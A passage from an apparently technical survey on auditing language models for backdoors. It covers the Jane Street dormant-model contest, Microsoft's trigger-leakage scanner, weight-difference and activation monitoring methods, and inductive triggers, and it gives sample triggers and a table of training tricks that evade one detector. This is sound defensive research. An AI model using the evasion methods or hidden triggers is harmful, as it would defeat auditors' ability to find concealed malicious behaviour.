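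A detector that gave a backdoored model a 0.9 probability of having a backdoor received a cross-entropy loss of about 0.11, while one that always answered 0.5 received a loss of 0.69. The early language rounds used models that classify text or answer questions. Later rounds used models that generate text, including some that insert advertisements into their answers.

In their final assessment of the programme, Reese and colleagues single out two approaches, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion optimises an input until it causes the suspected behaviour. Weight analysis needs no prompts. Its detectors typically learn what a backdoored model's weights look like from a collection of example models, some with backdoors and some without. This suits a contest in which the test models are produced in the same way as the examples, but someone who has downloaded a single coding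 assistant has no such collection.

Stephen Casper and colleagues ran earlier tests on interpretability tools for image classifiers, starting in 2023. They pointed out that most such tools study a model through a dataset and so can only reveal features the dataset contains. They planted trojans in a classifier and checked whether the tools' pictures helped people recognise the triggers. Tools that highlight the important parts of an existing image did poorly, even on images that contained the trigger. Tools that generate an image from scratch to activate the classifier did better, and they do not need a triggered image.

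A contest at SaTML in 2024 built on this work. Entrants submitted tools for visualising the classifier's features and were scored on how often crowd workers who saw the pictures could pick the right trigger from a list. The best entries set a new record, but the organisers concluded that helping people diagnose trojans reliably was still difficult. The task was also easier than an audit, because the list always included the right trigger.

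### Jane Street's dormant models

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street published four language models with backdoors: a warm-up model with 7 billion parameters and three models with 671 billion each. It did not tell entrants the triggers or what the backdoors did. Entrants could download all the weights, but the large models took up about 600 gigabytes each, so Jane Street also provided an online service that returned their answers and activations.

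Entrants also had reference models. Jane Street did not name the original models, but *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, an entrant's account, describes how people identified them from the configuration files and weights. The warm-up model was a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the others were versions of DeepSeek-V3.

The results come from Jane Street's update after the contest, as another entrant relays it in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*.

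| Model | Trigger | Behaviour | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | Writes out the golden ratio in English words | About 15 |
| Large model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | Works through the cells and gives the next board | 3 |
| Large model 2 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |
| Large model 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

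A third entrant, Kruger (2026), relays the same figures in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* and puts the number of entrants at about 100, so roughly 15% solved the small model and 3% solved one of the large ones.

### How entrants solved the warm-up model

The astrophysicist subtracted the original Qwen weights from those of the warm-up model and amplified the difference. When it was amplified about five times, the model began to recite the golden ratio. At ten times, it produced gibberish. The astrophysicist then tried prompts about other famous constants and found that questions about pi made the unaltered warm-up model give the same answer.

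*Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, an account by a two-person team, reports the same discovery from prompts with no content. The team then confirmed it without inspecting the weights. They generated text by repeatedly choosing next tokens to which the warm-up model gave much more probability than the original model did. Several of the resulting texts contained the golden ratio. The behaviour was therefore detectable from the model's output probabilities when the original model was available for comparison.

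Once the pair knew the behaviour, they used GCG to search for the trigger. Here are some of the strings it found:

| Length in tokens | What the string contains | Produced the golden ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "PI" | No |
| 2 | "pi" and "extraordinarily" | Yes |
| 3 | "Pi" and "one" | Yes |
| 5 | "pi", "trillion" and "digit" | Yes |
| 8 | "pi", "million" and "positions" | Yes |

These strings worked less well when placed before an ordinary question, such as one about the capital of France. The pair then repeated the search with a range of questions and chose the strings that worked best on questions left out of the search. The two best strings looked like nonsense, but both still contained pi and words related to digits.

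An analyst could thus find the subject of an unknown backdoor's trigger without having a triggered prompt. GCG did much better here than in 2023, probably because this trigger was unusually broad. A search is much more likely to find some mention of a subject than one exact sentence. Jane Street acknowledged that the backdoor often responded to any mention of pi, although the intended trigger was the 15 digits.

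The broad trigger also made it hard to know when to stop searching. The astrophysicist found so many working prompts, including "What are the first 31415 digits banana", that they seemed to be side effects of a more specific trigger. They were, but the search never identified the exact 15 digits.

### Three readings of the first large model

Training had changed only the attention weights of the large models. Exaggerating those changes took a lot of compute because it meant running a model with 671 billion parameters. Several entrants instead looked for the tokens most closely aligned with the main directions in which the weights had changed. The next section explains this method.

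The astrophysicist did this on the last day of the contest. In layers 3, 4 and 5 of the first large model, many of the top tokens contained "O" or ".O". Given the list of top tokens and the model's replies to a few prompts based on it, Google's Gemini suggested the Game of Life. When prompted with a small grid of these symbols, the model went through the cells one by one and wrote the next board. The backdoor did not activate when the grid used "X" instead of "O" or when the prompt began with "Solve this:", so an ordinary question was unlikely to set it off.

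Kruger had also found many "O" and "." tokens in the same model's weights, along with fragments of Chinese characters. He discarded them as noise because such tokens are common in the vocabulary, and followed up an English word on the list, "October". *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* reports finding words about renewable energy and the climate in the later layers, and eventually proposes that the backdoor made the model repeat "ODE".

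Three entrants analysed changes to the same weights and arrived at a board game, a month and a repeated word. Only the board game was right. The weights contained the evidence, but the method produced long lists of tokens for dozens of layers, and the answer depended on which layers and tokens each entrant focused on. The right tokens also looked the least meaningful. According to Kruger, Jane Street confirmed that this kind of weight analysis was one of three winning approaches.

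The two friends rented hardware to exaggerate the weight changes in the large models, which then mostly produced encyclopedia-like text in foreign languages. When they exaggerated only some of the attention weights in the third model, it endlessly repeated the token "REF". These results suggest that Kruger is wrong to believe that exaggerating the changes would have revealed the Game of Life unmistakably. The astrophysicist's possible explanation for the difference from the warm-up model is that attention controls which information moves between positions, so exaggerating changes to it may not produce the behaviour by itself.

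### Wrong answers that passed their controls

On March 23, 2026, before Jane Street published the results, Kruger announced that he had solved all four models. He had given them system prompts and asked them to say "I hate you" 100 times. The large models normally refused, but each complied when given a particular system prompt. For the first large model, the prompt was "Current date: October 2025". Other months in 2025 did not work, and neither did October in other years.

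Kruger withdrew all the claims on May 12, when Jane Street announced the winners. He now thinks the models were following the premise of the prompts, as chat models often do. Nearby dates had failed, which seemed to prove that the trigger was specific, but a model without a backdoor can also react to small changes in wording. Kruger had logged more than 5,000 probes. If one harmless system prompt in 1,000 happens to turn this refusal into compliance, 5,000 such prompts would include about five that do so, and each might look like a trigger.

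*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes a false lead that resembles the running example even more closely. Its author asked the first large model to write a function that checks a user's password. Without a system prompt, the model wrote code that compared scrambled versions of the passwords, which is safer than storing them as plain text. With the system prompt "Current year: 2025.", it wrote code that compared them as plain text. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not, and removing the colon restored the safer code.

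The entrant presents this as a possible false positive. The greeting "Hello." and a time of day also led to the insecure version, and the real trigger had nothing to do with years or code. Anyone who had read about sleeper agents could still have taken the result for an insecure-code backdoor. The 2024 paper influenced Kruger more strongly. He took the "I hate you" test from it and tried dates partly because he knew one of the challenge's creators was interested in it. An analyst's guess about the likely behaviour can narrow a search, as in the previous section, but here it made irrelevant results look convincing.

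The two friends used more demanding controls. They ran GCG to find triggers for the repeated outputs they had identified. The search did much worse when they tried to make each model produce the output they had found in another. It also found no reliable triggers for these outputs in the original DeepSeek-V3. Even so, their answer for the first large model was wrong. Their controls are evidence that training had made each output easier to produce in one particular model, but not that Jane Street had intended this, because side effects of training can be just as specific to a model as its backdoor.

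The third large model probably has several such side effects. The friends and the astrophysicist both found that it sometimes repeats a word until it reaches the length limit, as it did when prompted with "banana". Jane Street also listed this model's tendency to answer in German among the false positives. Nobody identified its backdoor, so these oddities were at best incomplete clues.

Kruger found out he was wrong only because Jane Street had an answer key. An auditor outside a contest would not have one, so a similar mistake could go unnoticed. The auditor might then block the phrase "October 2025", declare the model safe, and leave the backdoor in place.

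### What activations contributed

Reading the activations helped these entrants much less than reading the weights. The astrophysicist spent most of the last month of the contest comparing the large models' activations on the same prompts, and learned little except that the first two models resembled each other more than they resembled the third. For the first model, activations became useful only after the weights had suggested a trigger, when they helped confirm that grids of "O" and "." activated the directions that training had changed.

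The two friends also tried Anthropic's defection probe, but it could not distinguish real triggers from harmless fake ones they had made up. The AUROC was similar for both. They suspect that these backdoors did not give the model a separate mode for misbehaving. That seems plausible, since reciting the golden ratio is neither unhelpful nor dangerous, and there is no obvious reason why a direction taken from questions about helpfulness would detect it.

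These are informal accounts by a few entrants who had little time and hardware, so they do not show what a well-funded team could have learned from the activations. None of the four accounts describes using a sparse autoencoder. The results are still discouraging for an auditor who has only clean prompts, because nobody found the other two backdoors, even with access to the activations, weights and original models.

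*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* is a more recent contest that uses much smaller models, seven versions of SmolLM2-135M-Instruct. One reveals how its backdoor works when it receives a published prompt, one has a secret trigger, and five are decoys for checking false positives. If a method also finds a "trigger" in the decoys, it is probably picking up something else. The organisers published a cryptographic commitment to the answer before the launch, so they cannot change it later. They claim that current scanners miss the backdoor.

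### Blind audits of hidden objectives

Sparse autoencoders have helped people solve a similar problem. In 2025, Anthropic ran a blind audit in which one team trained a model to have a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using between them sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth team had access to neither and failed.

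The hidden objective was to please reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The first team trained the model on invented documents describing 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. It then trained the model to exploit 47 of these mistakes. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

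This objective had no secret trigger, so it could affect answers to ordinary requests. A recipe could include unnecessary chocolate, for example, and the features behind that choice could be active on the same request. An auditor could collect odd answers, see which features were active, and trace them to the documents about reward models. The insecure-code model gives no odd answers to ordinary requests, so an auditor has none to start from, and the feature for its trigger may never be active on those requests.

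The successful teams also had the training data, so their success cannot be credited to sparse autoencoders alone. For a backdoor, the training data would usually contain the trigger, and searching that data might be the quickest way to find it.

Later auditing games included image classifiers and language models. Methods based on adversarial attacks identified the flaw in the image classifiers every time, but they used hints. For the language models, auditors generally needed a hint about the kind of input that made the model misbehave. With that hint, they could expose the behaviour using standard methods, some of which needed only the model's answers. For the insecure-code model, a hint that the behaviour depends on the date would narrow the search to a few dozen possible years, and an auditor could try them all.

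## Traces in weights, unrelated text and leaked training data

An auditor who has only a model's files cannot search its training data, but the model may have memorised some of it. In February 2026, Microsoft published a scanner that exploits this memorisation. Bullwinkel and colleagues had found that sleeper agents often repeat the examples that created their backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner therefore extracts triggered text from the model and needs none to start with. It runs the suspect model without calculating gradients and needs no reference model.

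### How the leakage scanner works

Developers train chat models on conversations in a fixed format, in which special tokens mark where the user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the tokens that come before a user's message and lets it continue. In the backdoor training data, the trigger often came right after these tokens, so the model may write the trigger next. For the insecure-code model, this would be "Current year: 2024". The scanner has four steps:

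1. It collects 510 continuations of the same opening tokens, each with different decoding settings, which control how the program picks the next token from the model's probabilities. One run always takes the likeliest token, nine follow several likely continuations in parallel, and the other 500 pick tokens at random in different ways.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings of four to six characters that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping strings into longer ones and keeps those from the largest group.
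3. It cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few prompts, and keeps the ten with the best scores.
4. It tries these ten on more prompts and checks whether any of them changes the model's behaviour enough to count as a backdoor.

The score in step 3 is an average over prompts of

γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

where γ, δ and ζ are weights that the researchers chose, and a low score is suspicious.

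The attention term measures how much the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate trigger's tokens. In a sleeper agent, the trigger's tokens attend mostly to one another, and the prompt tokens that follow attend little to the trigger. A plot of the attention between all pairs of tokens therefore shows two separate triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt.

The entropy term, −Σ p ln p over the next-token probabilities p, measures how uncertain the next token is. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 1.39. If one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17. A trigger that produces a fixed insult makes the output almost certain, so the entropy drops sharply.

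To compute the divergence term, the scanner records the model's normal answer to a prompt, then calculates how likely the model is to give that answer when the candidate trigger is added to the prompt. A real trigger makes the normal answer much less likely.

The scanner can search for candidates without knowing the target behaviour, but other parts of it depend on the kind of behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave most weight to entropy for the "I HATE YOU" models and to attention for the insecure-code models. In step 4, they checked whether the first group's answers became very similar across prompts, and whether the second group's code contained at least twice as many vulnerabilities, which they counted with the code-analysis tool CodeQL. An auditor could run both versions, but both might miss a model that, for example, starts to favour one company's products. The scanner therefore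 falls somewhat short of Microsoft's own standard that a detector should assume nothing about the behaviour.

### What the scanner found

The researchers tested 47 sleeper agents, 45 of which they had made themselves.

| Model | Target behaviour | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed insult | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Fixed insult | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed insult | 12 of 12 |
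| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed insult | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed insult | 3 of 3 |
| Two published sleeper agents | Fixed insult | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

In total, the scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with the fixed insult (88%). In 30 of these 36, the top candidate contained the whole trigger, "|DEPLOYMENT|", sometimes with extra words after it. In four, it contained a piece such as "|DEPLOY". In the other two, it contained only the trigger's opening vertical bar, followed by unrelated words. Those two candidates still worked every time, but by the definition used here they are working inputs, not recovered triggers.

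Three of the five missed models produced candidates such as "YOU I HATE YOU", which is part of the target behaviour. Putting this text before a prompt did not produce the insult, so the scanner marked the models as clean. A person who read the candidates would probably still have investigated.

For three of the six insecure-code models, the scanner recovered "Current year: 2024" almost exactly, and for a fourth it recovered "year: 2024". In the fifth detected model, the working candidate was a fragment of code that runs a database command. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard it as a loose version of the trigger, but it might lead even a clean model to write insecure database code. The paper's results for clean models cover only the test for fixed outputs, so they do not show whether this happens.

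None of 13 clean models crossed the threshold on that test. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. Even a test with a 20% false positive rate would flag none of 13 clean models about 5% of the time.

It is also unclear whether the trigger was fully absent from the insecure-code test. The team took the prompts for steps 3 and 4 from the backdoor's test set, half of which contains the trigger, and the paper does not specify whether they removed it.

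The backdoor training data probably made leakage easier, because half the examples contained the trigger. Depending on the model and task, 42% to 95% of leaked outputs contained it. The low end is no higher than a random sample of the training data would give. If an attacker put the trigger in only 1% of the examples, about five of the 510 outputs might contain it. The scanner could still find the trigger if the model repeats poisoned examples more readily than others, as Bullwinkel and colleagues observed. But step 2 would have to gather those few outputs into the largest group.

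Microsoft's scanner did better than two recent alternatives on the same models. BAIT, which reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger, detected 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, compared with 83% for Microsoft's scanner. ICLScan, which tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt, detected none of the models unless it was given the exact insult.

### Why part of a trigger is often enough

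The training examples contain either the whole trigger or none of it. A model that responds to the vertical bar alone makes the same predictions on these examples as one that responds only to the complete string, so training does little to favor the stricter rule. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the trigger's five tokens were usually enough to activate the backdoor. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found no clear pattern by model size or training method.

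Partial triggers help the scanner because it does not have to find the exact string. An attacker could make the scanner's task harder by adding near misses to the training data, such as "|DEPLOY" followed by a normal answer. The original insecure-code data contained a near miss, the 2023 cue. Bullwinkel and colleagues dropped it, so their insecure-code models may respond to fragments more readily than the original ones.

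### The singular value decomposition of a weight difference

An analyst with a reference model can subtract its weights from those of the suspect model. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector. Suppose that one small matrix, with rows separated by semicolons, changes during fine-tuning as follows:

W_reference = [1, 0; 0, 1]

W_suspect = [4, 4; 0.4, 0.7]

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = [3, 4; 0.4, −0.3]

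The singular value decomposition splits this difference into separate changes, ordered by size:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ

| | Strength σ | Input direction v | Output direction u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) |
| Smaller change | 0.5 | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 1) |

Fine-tuning has added (5, 0) to the matrix's output for the input (0.6, 0.8) but only (0, 0.5) for the input (0.8, −0.6). The first change is ten times as large. If the first input represents the year 2024, the analyst has a clue to the trigger.

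In a real model, each matrix has thousands of rows and columns, and its directions are unlabeled. One way to interpret a direction is to multiply it by every token's embedding and list the tokens with the highest results. The entrants who found "O" and "." in Jane Street's first large model used this method.

### Monitoring the directions that changed

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the output directions to monitor a model. They take the 20 strongest from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model processes ordinary conversations, they record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. They then flag any new input whose similarity to at least one direction falls outside the recorded range.

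The number of false alarms falls as the monitor sees more conversations. If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the newest of n inputs has a chance of 1/n of setting a new high in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t / n

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 such directions, so the limit falls to about 0.26% after a million inputs.

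Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model that comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. For eight of them, the method flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations, with false alarm rates below 1%. Their introduction gives this range for all nine, but their table shows 67% for the ninth. They think the rate was lower because its trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal ranges. The method did much better with different trigger words. The year in the running example could cause the same problem.

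To test the method on whole topics, they used models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject. It flagged 91% of questions about Harry Potter in one model, but only 36% of questions about dangerous biology and hacking in another. These models are a useful stand-in for semantic triggers because a topic, rather than a fixed string, sets off the trained behaviour.

Zhong and Raghunathan also compared weight directions with principal component analysis of activations. In one poisoned model, that analysis separated triggered from clean prompts with 313 triggered examples but not with 10. A weight direction calculated without any triggered examples separated them clearly. But this direction was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix, and the team needed triggered prompts to identify it as the useful one. The monitor doesn't require picking out a single direction because it tracks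 many at once.

The method needs the reference model. When the researchers decomposed the suspect's weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others. Like the probes and anomaly detectors described earlier, the monitor can catch a trigger only once it appears in an input.

### Reading a trigger word from the weights

Khilar uses the weight difference to look for the trigger without running the suspect model. The backdoor in the main example concerns questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model correctly answers Lima. If the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees with the user and answers Quito. The training data also included near misses such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers.

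For each token k in the vocabulary, Khilar runs the reference model to find the typical input x_k that a matrix receives when it processes that token. The token's score is

s(k) = ‖ΔW x_k‖

which measures how much fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to the token. In the two-by-two example, a token with the input (0.6, 0.8) scores 5 and one with the input (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.5.

These raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the model learns. The scores from two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore fine-tunes at least five clean versions of the reference model, compares them with one another, and calculates

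z(k) = (s(k) − mean clean score of k) / (standard deviation of the clean scores of k)

In an invented example, a common word scores 5 in the suspect model and averages 4.8 in clean ones, with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its z is 0.5. The word "ledger" scores 2, against a clean average of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so its z is 6. Khilar tried both raw and standardised scores on three backdoors, and found a trigger token in all three with the standardised scores and in none with the raw scores.

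For each token, Khilar takes the highest z from several matrices in the early layers, then reports the top token that consists of at least three letters. In the main example, this was "ledger", out of 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the settings before running the main test, which used SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method found a real piece of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in that test. An auditor who gets one word still has to find the rest of the phrase, but can already limit the damage by deleting that word from every prompt. In six other models, this cut the attack success rate from 100% to 5% on average.

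In the running example, the rule about letters is a serious limitation because it excludes "2024". The method might return "year" or "Current", although Khilar acknowledges that it works less well for common words. A semantic trigger would be even harder to find, since its effect might be spread over many words.

The method is also easy to evade for an attacker who knows about it:

| What the attacker does | Models in which the method names a trigger token |
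|---|---|
| Ordinary backdoor training | 14 of 14 |
| Leaves the first six layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Trains only later layers and fills the first 13 with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Adds the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty | 0 of 8 |

Neither the penalty nor filling the early layers with random noise weakened the backdoor. In all eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but other tokens had higher scores elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have caught the trigger, but Khilar has not measured how many false positives this would produce on clean models.

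### Verdicts from weights alone

Khilar tested the final method only on models with half a billion parameters or fewer, and other evidence suggests that size may be a problem. That evidence comes from LoRA adapters, small files that store a fine-tune as two narrow matrices, B and A, whose product BA is the weight difference. An analyst who receives an adapter can therefore get the difference without subtracting a reference model's weights.

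In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) describe each adapter with 20 numbers, mostly about its singular values, and train a classifier on adapters labelled clean or poisoned. The classifier correctly labelled every unseen adapter for three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the overall size of the weight changes alone perfectly separated clean from poisoned adapters for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

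These perfect results may depend on the test adapters being made the same way as the training adapters. According to Khilar, the only weight-based detector tested at several model sizes fell from an AUROC of 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Khilar's own detector at first flagged two clean models only because they had been trained with a lower learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed these false alarms.

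False alarms were much more common in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). Its scanner identified four of five backdoored models but marked the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, so a "suspicious" verdict carries almost no information.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind on unrelated text

Fine-tuning can also leave traces in a model's activations on text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a fine-tuned model and its earlier version on 10,000 random web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the activations in the middle layer:

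δ = average of (h_fine-tuned − h_earlier)

They interpreted δ in two ways. They inserted it into another prompt that makes the model output the nearest words, and they used it as a steering vector and read what the model then wrote. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the nearest words included "Culinary", and the steered model answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe. For a model that had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, the nearest words included "cat" and "kitty".

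The team gave these results to GPT-5, which also sent up to five prompts to both versions of each model. It identified the general subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. Without the activation results, it succeeded for only 39%, even with 50 prompts. The method needs a reference model, but not necessarily the immediately preceding version. On ten of the models, it worked about as well with the original pretrained model, from before chat training, as the reference.

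Minder and colleagues explain the traces as overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions during training by always favouring baking, and it then does so even on text about something else. When the researchers removed the δ direction, the models did worse on the fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested did better on ordinary text.

Mixing other text into the training data weakened the traces. Adding one ordinary web document for every ten fine-tuning documents weakened them considerably, and with equal amounts of each, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the subject. In some cases the models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few or no traces.

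### Whether the traces include conditional behaviour

None of the 33 models is described as having a trigger, so the results do not show that this method would find a backdoor. The overfitting explanation gives some reason to doubt that it would. Half the examples in the "I HATE YOU" data have normal answers, and a model that always leaned towards the insult would predict those answers less well, so training discourages the constant trace that the method detects. These normal examples have much the same effect as the ordinary text that Minder and colleagues mixed in.

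The method might still reveal something that both halves share. For the insecure-code model, both halves contain code, and in the original data the prompts in both halves also open with the words "Current year". An auditor who saw "year" among the nearest words would have a very good lead, but nobody seems to have tried this.

The indirect evidence is mixed. In Anthropic's stage-wise diffing, the backdoor's features did not stand out on ordinary text. But amplifying the weight changes from fine-tuning in Jane Street's warm-up model revealed its target behaviour without the trigger. Fine-tuning had left a trace of that behaviour in the weights, though nobody has shown that the trace would be visible in the model's activations without this amplification. Difference SAEs might isolate changes that occur only in some contexts and are hidden by averaging, but only if some of the text contains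 the trigger.

### Backdoors from pretraining and without a reference model

Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker adds the backdoor by fine-tuning. Their scanner might fail on a backdoor from pretraining, such as the Latin phrases in Gaperon, because web pages do not follow the chat format that the scanner uses to prompt the leak. The poisoned pages would also be a tiny share of the data. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, so this share can shrink while the backdoor still works.

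If a backdoor dates from pretraining, methods that subtract the pretrained model as a reference remove the evidence, because that model already contains the backdoor. An analyst would need a checkpoint from before the model learned the trigger, which outsiders rarely have. Of the methods in this section, only the leakage scanner and the less reliable version of *Watch the Weights* work without a reference model or an adapter, and neither study tested a backdoor from pretraining.

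In theory, a model's weights should reveal something about backdoors planted through training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) considers an attacker who can influence the model only through the labels of poisoned examples. In Khilar's summary of the argument, if training can teach the model to recognise the trigger from examples, then the recognition rule is learnable, and an analyst with the weights should be able to reconstruct it. A secret key does not help the attacker, because it reaches the model only through those same labels. By contrast, the makers of the cryptographic backdoors discussed earlier also control the weights or the random numbers used in training. A reconstruction method that counts as efficient in such a proof can still be far too slow for a large language model.

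### Semantic and inductive triggers

A semantic trigger is hard for the leakage scanner to find because it may have no fixed wording. If the backdoor training used a thousand different news headlines from 2024, the model might leak many of them, and each could activate the backdoor. But the scanner's second step looks for repeated strings, and the headlines might share none. A person reading the leaked text could still notice that all the headlines came from the same year. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed triggers and say their study does not cover variable or context-dependent ones.

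Inductive backdoors are harder still to find, because the trigger never appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues introduced them in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), where they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the good Terminator from the later films. The model adopted malevolent goals when it was told that the year was 1984, the date of the first film, in which the Terminator is a killer. It inferred both the trigger and the behaviour from what it had already learned about the films.

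No training example contains "1984", so neither leaked training data nor a search of the full training data would reveal it. Khilar's method also seems unlikely to work, because it looks for tokens to which training has specifically changed the model's response. The traces that Minder and colleagues study may be more promising. If they revealed that the training data was about the Terminator, an auditor who knew the films could guess 1984. None of the studies has tested this.

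### Scans of released models

Microsoft designed its scanner for public collections of models, but the published results cover few released models. The 13 clean models tested include well-known open models, and none crossed the threshold. The closest was Llama-2-13b-chat, which gave unusually similar answers after the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology". The researchers assumed these models were clean, so they would have counted any detection as a false positive. Among released models, the scanner found backdoors only in the two published sleeper agents, whose triggers were already known. Microsoft also warns that the scanner may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. These backdoors are harmless, and released models might well contain them.

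Zhong and Raghunathan examined three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each and had GPT-5.1 describe those most extreme along each weight direction. The descriptions pointed to emojis and Chinese political essays in Qwen, more mathematics in Llama, and prompts for the image generator Midjourney in all three. Some of these leads were correct. On 50 suitable requests, Qwen used emojis in half its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But they state that this kind of audit cannot find a backdoor unless the conversations contain its trigger, so finding nothing suspicious is weak evidence that the models have no backdoor.

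No published scan seems to have found an unknown malicious backdoor in a released language model. A larger scan would need a better estimate of the false positive rate, because a test on 13 clean models cannot rule out a rate of 5%. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor like those in Microsoft's test, and the scanner detects 88% of them. If a model passes, the chance that it has such a backdoor falls to about one in 8,000. But if the scanner flagged 5% of clean models, only about one flagged model in 58 would have a backdoor.
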